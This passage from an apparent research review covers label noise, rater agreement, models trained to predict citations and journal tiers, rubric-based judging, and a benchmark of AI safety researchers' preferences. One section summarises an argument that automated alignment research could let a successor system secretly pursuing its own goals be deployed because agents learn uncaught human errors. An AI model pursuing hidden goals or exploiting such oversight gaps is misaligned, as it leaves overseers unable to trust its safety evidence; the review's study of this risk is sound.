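| 77% | 0.87 | 1.9 |

The last column comes from scoring each choice +1 if it matches the majority view and −1 otherwise. Noisy labels then average 2p − 1, compared with 1 for noise-free labels. Random error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the weaker signal takes about 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels, which equals 1/(2a − 1). For pairwise comparisons, 2a − 1 is also kappa, so the multiplier is 1/kappa. The mathematicians who judged proofs for beauty had an estimated kappa of 0.17, so they would need to provide about six times the noise-free number of labels.

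Low agreement makes the number of labels needed very uncertain. The 53% figure comes from 370 comparisons, so chance could move it by about five points. At 58% the multiplier would be 6, and at 50% no number of labels would be enough.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) derive a similar rule. They assume that examples form two clusters with opposite correct answers, and that some labels are wrong. Training still gives a low error if the share of wrong labels is below one half by at least a margin proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels. Halving that margin therefore requires roughly four times as many labels.

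The margin also grows as the clusters become more spread out, because it includes a factor of (2 + γ)/γ, where γ measures how concentrated they are. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 raises this factor from 3 to 21 and the number of labels needed about 49-fold. Good and bad proposals probably don't form neat clusters, so training could require many labels even without noise.

Still, preference training often copes with noisier labels than these. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, are noise. At exactly 25%, two raters would agree only 62.5% of the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results followed the same scaling trend as those without noise, though slightly less closely, and the trend may take more comparisons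 to emerge.

### What pooling buys

If each rater independently matches the majority view with probability 0.80, the majority of three raters matches it with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. With five raters, the probability rises to 94.2%. If each rater's probability is 0.62 instead, the majority of three matches only 68% of the time.

When an AI model can write as many proposals as anyone wants, it is usually better to have each rater label a different pair than to pool several raters' labels on the same pair. By the label-cost rule, training on majorities of three takes 1.6 pairs to match one noise-free pair, or 4.8 labels, because each pair needs three. Giving every rater a different pair takes only 2.8 labels. Pooling makes more sense when pairs are scarce, or for a test set, where each label has to be right.

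These figures assume that every pair is equally hard. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a more realistic kind of noise, in which raters reverse close choices more often than clear ones. With this kind of noise, the formula overstates p. Suppose everyone agrees on 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Agreement is again 68%, but even a perfect judge could predict a rater's choice only 68% of the time, rather than the 80% the formula gives. Pooling raters wouldn't help, because two panels of three would still agree on 68% of pairs, whereas they would agree on 81% if every rater were 80% reliable on every pair.

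Baig and colleagues found that averaging two researchers' scores did not improve agreement with others (57%, against 59% for single researchers). If the scores contained ordinary noise, averaging would be expected to add only about three points, too few to detect in 44 comparisons, so the lack of a gain doesn't show that the scores are random.

### Why a perfect judge gets a mediocre score

A judge that always gave the majority view would match a single rater's label only with probability p, because the rater gives that view only with probability p. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) note that language-processing researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the upper bound on a model's performance. Under the noise model, that bound is too low. If two researchers agree 68% of the time, a perfect judge would match either one's labels 80% of the time.

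The same reasoning converts a test score into an estimate of how good the judge is. A judge that matches the majority view with probability m scores mp + (1 − m)(1 − p). If p is 0.80, a score of 74% means m is 0.90. A score reliably above p would show that the disagreement was not all random, since no judge can predict random errors.

### When nobody is noisy

Random errors do little harm beyond their cost because they are unrelated to what the proposals contain. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that if labels are flipped independently of content and the features are normally distributed, standard training still learns the right direction of preference. This reasoning doesn't apply to differences in taste, because they depend on content.

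Suppose every pair of proposals has a broader one and a deeper one, and 60% of researchers always prefer the broader one while 40% always prefer the deeper one. Two random researchers agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The formula gives p = 0.60, as it would if everyone preferred breadth and made mistakes 40% of the time, even though nobody here has made a mistake.

More data then makes the judge more confident in predicting the majority's preference. A panel of 101 researchers voting by majority would choose breadth about 98% of the time, so its labels would look almost noise-free because the vote hides the preferences of those who favor depth. If each label were instead one researcher's choice, a judge that knew who made it could predict every label, but without that information it could do no better than 60%.

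In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that the cause of disagreement cannot be identified from anonymous choices. An even split could mean that everyone is guessing, that two camps hold firm and opposite views, or that everyone thinks the options are equal but has to choose one. All three produce the same labels, however many people answer.

Uncertainty about whether disagreement is error or taste also affects methods that correct for noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), for example, assumes that the rate of flipped labels is known, but in practice tunes it to the data. If the flipped labels actually reflect a minority's taste, the method corrects for that taste as if it were error.

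### Asking the same person twice

Repeated judgments can separate the two. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other gives the stable part of the disagreement. In the breadth and depth example, different people disagree 48% of the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so all 48 points are stable. If everyone preferred breadth but erred 40% of the time, both rates would be 48% and the difference would be zero. The subtraction also works on averages over many pairs, so no single pair needs judgments from many people. It doesn't distinguish careless answers from forced choices between options people consider equal. Telling those apart requires letting people say they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data.

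Researchers rarely ask annotators to judge the same item twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of these either collected the second judgment in the same session, when people may remember their first answers, or didn't report the time between judgments.

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. People disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time. The 7.5-point gap is the stable difference between people, so more than three-quarters of the disagreement was inconsistency. The stable share was largest, about a third, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually consider more objective than spotting offensive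 language. Earlier annotators had found these items contentious, so the overall rates may not be typical.

The evidence on preferences is thinner. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot replies to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. By the formula, that would mean each choice matched the person's settled preference about 80% of the time. If AI safety researchers were equally inconsistent, noise alone, without any difference in taste, could explain why they agree with one another only 68% of the time. However, choosing between chatbot replies is not much like choosing between research projects.

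Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the task twice, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. The expert had designed the labels, but the kappas between attempts were only 0.17 to 0.29, not much higher than those between journal reviewers. The study covers only one reader, and with gaps this long, some of the changes may have been real changes of mind, which repeating the task cannot distinguish from noise.

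### Errors that everyone shares

All these calculations measure how well raters match the majority view, which may be wrong. Suppose raters choose the better proposal 80% of the time on 70% of pairs, but on the other 30% the weaker proposal sounds so novel that 90% of raters choose it. These raters agree with each other more often than raters who are right 80% of the time on every pair (72% versus 68%), but they are right less often (59% versus 80%). Pooling their votes can't raise accuracy above 70%, because larger panels choose the wrong proposal more reliably on the misleading pairs.

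Having raters judge the same items again doesn't expose this kind of error, since a biased rater can be perfectly consistent. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared two rounds of annotations of the same 50 research papers by people and by an AI model. The model repeated its own judgments more consistently than people did, but the paper warns that it may have been repeating the same bias. Detecting such a bias requires comparing the judgments with outcomes or with those of judges who have different biases.

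### The cost of keeping only agreed cases

Many projects deal with disagreement by discarding unclear comparisons. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports this practice with an experiment in which reward models learned better from less noisy data. But the experiment varied the amount of noise, so it doesn't show that discarding part of a fixed set of labels improves the set.

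When disagreement is random, filtering often wastes information. Baig and colleagues raised agreement from 68% to 83% by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. By the label-cost rule, the 58 labels are worth about 21 noise-free ones, and the 18 only about 12. The higher agreement may justify that loss in a benchmark, but not in training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 clear preferences from 821 judgments, because people repeated slight preferences only 58.6% of the time and strong ones 73.9%. Those rates imply that a slight preference carries about a third as much information as a strong one, which is a reason to give slight preferences less weight rather than discard them.

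When disagreement reflects taste, filtering also changes what the judge learns. Suppose a project keeps only the pairs on which three raters all agree. If 60% of researchers prefer breadth and 40% prefer depth, 28% of the pairs that contrast the two survive, and 77% of those favour breadth. The filter has removed most of the evidence that the field is divided and made the majority look larger than it is. Agreement among a few raters also doesn't show that a case is uncontested. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that new annotators disagreed about items on which the original ones had been unanimous.

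A judge tested only on the surviving pairs will also look better than it is, because the test leaves out the difficult choices, which are often the ones a researcher would most want advice on.

Some methods can't avoid discarding contested cases. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that when a population contains several types of people, anonymous choices cannot reveal its average preference, however many there are, although it helps to know which comparisons came from the same person. They also study methods that train a policy on comparisons without first building a reward model. Even with a label from every type on every pair, the only such method guaranteed to find the best policy for the average preference learns solely from pairs on which all types agree. In the breadth and depth example, that would leave no data. Shirali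 and colleagues conclude that using the contested pairs requires training individualised reward models, which takes more training and storage.

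## How is a model trained to judge research, and how well does it do?

Two projects avoid the cost of individualised reward models by using choices that whole communities have already made. Tong and colleagues use citations, and Gong and colleagues use journal tiers. These labels cost almost nothing and pool thousands of decisions, but they don't record who disagreed.

### Predicting citations

Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv, a free online archive, up to the end of 2024. Older papers and papers in larger fields collect more citations regardless of merit, so the researchers paired papers from the same narrow subject area and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the gap in citations was at least eight and at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations therefore qualified, but a pair with 100 and 75 did not. This produced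 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge is a general-purpose language model trained further with reinforcement learning. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and names the one it expects to have more citations. The model answers each pair eight times. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning. The training algorithm then subtracts the pair's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the right ones. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

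In one example, the trained judge compared a new algorithm for training language models with a technique for generating practice instructions. It correctly chose the algorithm, reasoning that optimisation algorithms stay relevant for longer than data-generation methods, which change quickly. This is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it compares two kinds of paper and barely assesses the quality of either one.

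Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues test every pair of papers in both orders and count an answer only if it is right both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25% and always choosing the first paper scores 0. Before training, their smallest model scored 5.3%, well below chance, so its choices must have depended mostly on the order. After training, it scored 61.9%. Some of that gain came from learning to ignore the order, and the published scores don't separate this from better judgment.

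Training raised the best judge's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. This judge has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% without special training. The 11-pair difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), while the trained judge did better in mathematics and physics. A majority vote of three other general-purpose models reached 84.4%, though each model saw a pair in only one order. Training therefore brought a fairly small model to about the same accuracy as larger ones, which is useful for a judge that has to make millions of comparisons.

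### How far the citation judge generalises

Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on newer papers and on other measures of success. These are the 30-billion-parameter model's scores, all under the two-order rule:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
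| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

A language model's training data may include evidence of a paper's later success, so the papers from 2025 help check whether the judge relies on that information. Accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from the last four months of 2025, whose outcomes can't have been in the training data because the underlying model had already been released. However, those papers had less than a year to collect citations, and early citations tend to underrate novel work.

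The peer-review test was easy, which makes the high score less impressive. Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest. The median gap between paired papers' average scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Choosing between two respectable submissions is much harder. The main test is also easier than the training data, because the more cited paper in each pair had to lead by at least 32 citations and by at least half its own total.

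A separate version of the judge, trained only on computer science, also improved in fields outside its training data. Its accuracy rose by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 for the version trained on all fields. Its gains were about a third as large, though it was also trained on only a tenth as many pairs. In biology, it judged nine more pairs correctly out of 160.

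Two further tests checked whether the judge merely recognises the style of famous laboratories or fashionable topics. One used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, in the same quarter and subject area. The other used 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge must have learned more than who writes well-cited papers and which broad topics attract citations.

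### Predicting journal tiers

Gong and colleagues ask for a coarser judgment based on less information. They had an AI model summarise each published article as a 120- to 150-word pitch covering the problem, the gap in earlier work, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution. They told it to leave out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch is for a study of whether employers think less of a job applicant who lists video gaming on a résumé than of one who lists volleyball.

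The researchers then fine-tuned existing language models, which means continuing their training on a small set of examples. For each pitch, the model assigns a probability to each of four labels: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. The correct label is the tier of the journal that published the article. Training reduces the loss

−log(probability of the correct label).

Raising that probability from 25% to 80% cuts the loss from 1.39 to 0.22. The model writes no reasoning. Each field supplied between 2,094 and 5,593 examples, and training three models in all eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on graphics processors.

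The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would score 25%.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
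| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Picking the best model in each field by its test score slightly inflates the scores in both columns, but all 24 fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions, by 35 points on average. Unlike the citation judge, these models learned little that worked in other fields. Models trained on management averaged 32% to 38% in those fields, compared with 65% for the best models trained on each field's own journals.

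### Editors against the model

In management, Gong and colleagues recruited 48 editors and board members to rate the same 120 pitches. Each expert rated eight, so each pitch received about three ratings. Individual experts chose the right tier 36.2% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tied vote, while the best fine-tuned model was right on 59.2% of all 120. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which experts did well.

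The experts' agreement depends heavily on the measure. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.047. Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale but here gives credit for near misses, was 0.307. The experts therefore shared some sense of which ideas were better but divided the tiers differently.

This matters because the test gives credit only for the exact tier. An editor could rank every pitch perfectly and still score 25%, the same as guessing, by being one tier too strict and calling exceptional ideas strong, strong ideas fair, and everything else limited. The fine-tuned model was trained on 4,479 examples of how journals separate the tiers, while the editors had only a written description of each tier.

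GPT-5.2 named the right tier in management only 31% of the time, but when Gong and colleagues showed it two pitches and asked which was better, it was right on 78.7% of 300 pairs. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the paired task from 76.0% to 84.3%, but most of the untrained models' apparent failure came from misplacing the boundaries between tiers. Nobody gave the editors the paired version, so their true disadvantage may be much smaller than 17.6 points.

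Noise in individual ratings explains only part of the gap. A second panel of 174 junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority vote was right 40.8% of the time. Random samples of those votes the size of the expert panel were right 36.1% of the time, so seven times as many votes added less than five percentage points. If the juniors had differed from the journals only by random error, pooling should have helped more. They seem to have shared a different view of either the ideas or where the tiers begin.

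### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A judge is more useful if its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. In every field, the fine-tuned models' confidence, meaning the probability they gave to their chosen label, was higher on average when they were right than when they were wrong. The editors' confidence was barely higher when they were right, averaging 3.58 out of 5 compared with 3.46 when they were wrong.

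Gong and colleagues therefore suggest letting the model abstain. On the 10% of pitches where the models were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. Accuracy falls as the model answers more questions. One management model was right on its 12 most confident predictions, 73% of the top quarter and 70% of the top half. It was right on 58.3% of all 120 pitches, so it must have been right on about 47% of the less confident half. People would still have to judge those pitches, and the management experts did no better than 42% on the full range.

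Agreement between models can serve the same purpose. Four fine-tuned management models agreed on 51 of the 120 pitches and were right on 71% of them. Within this group, they correctly labeled all 14 exceptional pitches but only 6 of the 12 strong ones.

Gong and colleagues propose using the models' confident predictions to sort submissions and sending the rest to human reviewers, without replacing peer review. They calculate that accuracy would reach 77.5% if one could pick the right answer whenever either the models or the expert majority had it. This is an upper limit, since it requires knowing which one to believe. The figure would be about the same if the models and the experts were right about unrelated sets of pitches. Two judges assessing the same quality should tend to be right on the same clear cases, though many of the experts' correct answers were probably luck, which would hide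 some of the overlap.

In these experiments, the model's confidence is about which journal will publish an idea. A model can confidently and correctly predict that an idea on an unfashionable topic will appear in a minor journal, even if the idea is good. Abstaining when confidence is low removes uncertain guesses about what a field will do, but it can't reveal a prejudice behind a confident prediction.

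### Training on older records

These judges also go out of date. A management model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The older version rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. Gong and colleagues think competition for space in top journals had raised the standard, while the qualities journals look for stayed much the same.

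That is plausible, since the older model still beat the expert vote, and a shift in the boundaries would lower its score without affecting its ranking. But the older training set was also a quarter smaller, which could also have lowered its score. A test on pairs would have distinguished a higher bar from a change in taste. Retraining easily corrects for a higher bar, but it lags behind a change in taste, as it would have when astronomers adopted elliptical orbits.

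### Is it taste?

These judges predict a citation count or a journal's tier, so they can beat experts at the prediction without necessarily being better judges of research. An editor who recognises an excellent idea would be marked wrong if the idea ended up in a minor journal because the study was badly run. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this happens, and that even a perfect judge of ideas would not predict journal tier perfectly. The experts were also answering a slightly different question. The survey asked them to rate the quality of the idea, although the rubric they used linked each level to a type of journal.

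Tong and colleagues reply that taste is shared rather than private. They cite David Hume, who thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant, who treated taste as a sense that people share. On this view, citations record the scientific community's verdict, though Tong and colleagues accept that the record is imperfect, especially for work that takes years to gain recognition. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that taste belongs partly to institutions, and call journal tiers a proxy for a field's evaluation of work rather than a measure of its merit. They consider citations a worse target because they arrive years later and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They consider an editor's decision to accept a paper closer to the judgment they want to teach.

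If taste means the community's verdict, the trained models have learned some of it. But by that definition, any expert who disagrees with the community is wrong, and the experiments can't show that a model judges merit better than the expert. Hume's standard of taste also required qualified, unprejudiced critics, whereas a citation count includes everyone who cited the paper for any reason.

A more practical problem with the journal tiers is that a pitch's topic can reveal its tier. In psychology, the second tier includes a journal of environmental psychology, the third includes journals on happiness, ageing and the psychology of women, and the fourth includes journals on religion and on infants. A model could therefore learn to place many pitches by subject without judging the idea. Some of the economics results fit this explanation. When the best economics model placed a pitch in one of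 the two lower tiers, which include journals on health, history, agriculture and insurance, it was right more than 90% of the time. For the top two tiers, where many journals cover the same topics, it was right 64% and 48% of the time.

Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't be enough, because untrained models score near chance. This isn't convincing, since fine-tuning provides thousands of labelled examples of which topics belong in which tier, and the untrained models had no such information. The paired test in management is better evidence, because most of the journals there are general, so topic is less of a clue to tier. A test with pitches cut to 40–60 words is also better evidence, and on it the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. But a much smaller model, which had done better on full pitches, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Two judges can therefore get similar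 scores in the usual test even though one depends far more on how the text is written.

Another problem is that both projects train on finished papers. The citation judge reads abstracts, which usually announce the results. The pitches are meant to leave results out, but the one about video gaming still mentions "a disconnect between potential skill benefits and actual hiring biases", which sounds like a finding that a researcher deciding whether to run the study would not have known. Using proposals written before the work began would be a stricter test, and so would testing whether the journal judge can identify which papers from a single journal later proved important.

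### Can taste be written down?

An alternative to learning from examples is to write down what makes research good. In rubric-based reward, a language model scores each output against a list of criteria, and the combined score becomes the reward. People can read a rubric, argue about it and correct it, which they can't do with the billions of numbers inside a fine-tuned model.

Gong and colleagues doubt that a rubric can capture taste. They gave 11 leading models of March 2026 a rubric based on novelty and usefulness, and the models averaged 31.1% in management. Six never used the lowest tier, and one put 87% of pitches in a single tier. Two other versions of the instructions, one of which described the kinds of journal in each tier, did not close the gap. But the paired test showed that much of this failure came from misplacing the boundaries between tiers, which a description such as "meaningful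 contributions" does little to define.

SoundnessBench, the test by Ho and colleagues, shows a similar problem. The models recognised 91.8% of the sound plans but rejected only 26.0% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they rejected 80.1% of the unsound plans but recognised only 36.2% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates barely changed, from 58.9% to 58.2%. On average, the stricter instructions made the models reject more plans without making them better at telling good plans from bad. The effect varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 improving and GPT-5.4 rejecting every plan.

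The labels in that benchmark come from reviewers who had read the full papers, so a plan labeled unsound might have looked sound before its results were known. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether a model does better when it has to explain itself. They used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning before naming a tier. These models reached 40.3%, well below the 55.0% to 59.2% of the models trained to produce only the label. Gong and colleagues conclude that taste is hard to break into steps, and that both people and models can judge worse when they have to spell out their reasons.

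The training details allow other explanations. An answer earned 1 for the exact tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided the reasoning pointed to the same label. If all four tiers are equally common, a model that guesses earns 0.40 on average by answering "strong" but only 0.325 by answering "exceptional". The reward therefore favoured the middle tiers when a model was unsure, although the test gave no credit for near misses. Accuracy also fell sharply when the label didn't match the reasoning, and came close to that of the directly trained models when it did, so some of the shortfall came from labels that didn't follow from the reasoning.

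The citation judge is evidence that reasoning does not always hurt, because it also learned by reinforcement learning with written reasoning and improved by 13 points. It had 160 times as many examples and only had to choose between two papers. Tong and colleagues did not train a version without reasoning, so their judge might have done better without it.

### How much the criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues tested more carefully what rubrics leave out. They compared models that see only a text's scores on written criteria with full models that also read the text. To find the criteria, they had AI models study examples of successful and unsuccessful work and propose features that might separate the two.

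Each model's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5, so only the excess over 0.5 counts as signal. For example, if the criteria reached 0.68 and the full model reached 0.80, the criteria would capture 0.18/0.30, or 60%, of the full model's signal. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64% of the signal for winning prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations.

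A low share might only mean that nobody had thought of the right criteria. To check this, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the fish in a new catch already carry tags from the last one, few fish remain uncaught. In the same way, if a new round of proposals mostly repeats old criteria, few are left to find. When the last round improves the model by G and a fraction μ of its proposals are new, they estimate the value of the missing criteria as at most

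G × μ / (1 − μ).

If the gain is 0.01 and 20% of proposals are new, the missing criteria would add at most 0.0025. This estimate assumes that searches find the more valuable criteria first, so it could miss an important criterion that is hard to think of. Better wording and stronger AI scorers did not close the gap either.

What the criteria miss affects which papers the models pick. When the two models disagreed about which paper was the citation success, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 for acceptance and 1.3 to 1 for selection as a conference highlight. The criteria also captured less when more people had taken part in a decision. Citations come from the largest group, so they may be the hardest of these targets to explain in words.

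Spangher and colleagues don't call the missing part tacit knowledge, because they can only rule out other explanations. They removed the influence of topic, venue, year and dozens of other variables, but some irrelevant cue may remain. Two people examined texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria undervalued, and found that many were clearly written, had a surprising turn or seemed novel. A judge that learns from whole texts will reward novelty, which is part of research taste, along with clear writing, which is part of the presentation, and nobody can inspect its criteria to see how much each one counts.

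When an AI model writes the candidates, choosing among them by a rubric also loses some of the qualities that the rubric leaves out. Spangher and colleagues generated sets of texts, such as stories and answers to questions, and had both models rank them. The full model's top choice was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria-only model's ranking, while the criteria-only model's top choice was at about the 60th percentile in the full model's. Nobody has repeated this experiment with research proposals, and it can't show which top choice was better because humans didn't rate the generated texts.

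Spangher and colleagues recommend rubrics where written criteria capture nearly all of the preference, and advise more caution where they don't. For research, a rubric seems best suited to faults people can name, such as an unfair comparison or a measurement that doesn't match the hypothesis. Learning from examples recovers more of what a community prefers, including preferences its members would be embarrassed to write down.

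## Can models match the judgment of AI safety researchers?

Researchers can at least check a citation judge against later citations, but in AI safety they may not know whether a project was worth doing even after they finish it. A method that stops current models from deceiving their users might fail on much more capable future models. Yet some plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on AI models to do most of the safety research, including choosing some of what to study.

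### Why mistakes may go unnoticed

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan of this kind for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A trusted AI agent helps people study its successor and estimate the probability that the successor is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the risk looks low enough, people deploy the successor, which helps assess the next system, and they hand over more of the research at each step. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could lead people to deploy a dangerous system they believe is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

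Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy ones don't, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus. The worrying ones are those where human judgment is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues count deciding which research directions are worth pursuing among them. An agent that learns such a task from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't catch.

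Combining evidence is also a fuzzy task. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance rises to about 5%. AI agents that share training data and methods may make more correlated errors than a group of people would.

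Other sciences have recovered from bad collective judgment. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and then special relativity made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't count on this kind of correction, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe. They see two other ways to train agents for these tasks. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but this is difficult to verify without already being able to grade the hard task. Developers could also break hard judgments into parts that people can check, but some of those parts would still need expert judgment.

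This argument is mostly about what could happen, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the errors in current models' research are fairly easy to catch. Nobody knows how often safety researchers are wrong about which projects matter. An experiment can measure how often they agree with each other and whether a model can predict their choices.

### Building a test from researchers' preferences

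Baig and colleagues built their benchmark, TASTE, for this purpose. They started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched to a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and editing and additions produced a final set of 45. The same model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection left three per question, or 135 in total. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which raised their quality but made them less novel.

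Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (what a full-time safety researcher might propose) and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each batch of 15 proposals, they had 90 minutes to work alone and 60 minutes for discussion.

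Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, who had scored the same proposals but had not joined that researcher's discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

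Discussion alone didn't help, and strong confidence alone helped only a little. The two together gave 68% agreement, but on only about 60 comparisons. One researcher supplied around half of them, and that person's agreement with the others rose just from 59% to 62%. The improvement is plausible, since discussion can correct a misreading, but it needs a larger test.

Almost three-quarters of the scores were 2 or 3, so the researchers were often choosing between proposals they thought were about equally good. This makes the low agreement at the start less surprising.

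The final benchmark uses only judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, on pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed these filters, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Choosing different pairs to drop gives estimates between 70% and 82%. One researcher provided 38 of the 92 labels.

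### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5, an Anthropic model, assign each of 129 disagreements a main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
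| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and unfamiliarity with earlier work account for about a third of the disagreements. Clearer proposals and more time should remove many of these. Experiments would gradually settle the differences in expectations in other fields, but some of these differences concern how future AI systems will behave. Only about a fifth of the disagreements were mainly about what the researchers valued. In one, a researcher liked a simple check of whether attacks on a model leave detectable traces because it seemed a natural first step, while another researcher thought it lacked novelty. They discussed it and understood each other's reasons, but kept their rankings.

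These shares are rough. An AI model wrote the summaries and then sorted them in a separate pass, assigning each disagreement only one main cause. People are also unreliable at explaining their own preferences, as the experiment with swapped photographs showed.

### How the models scored

Each model received two proposals and the instructions given to the researchers, then estimated the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first proposal. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's estimates over both orders of the proposals, and over versions of the prompt with and without the question the proposals were written to answer.

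Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%) were close to chance, though they are among the strongest models on other tests. The lowest of the 19 scores was 41%. The published scores cover only models released up to July 2026.

Even the best score is only weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 was right on about 55 of the 92 pairs, compared with 46 expected from guessing. A single guessing model would do this well about 4% of the time, but if 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do so about half the time. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which makes luck a less likely explanation. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when it compared proposals and when it scored them one at a time.

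Fable 5 also did much better on some pairs than others:

| Type of pair | Fable 5, question shown | Fable 5, question hidden | Held-out researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for different questions (74 pairs) | 69% | 61% | 76% |
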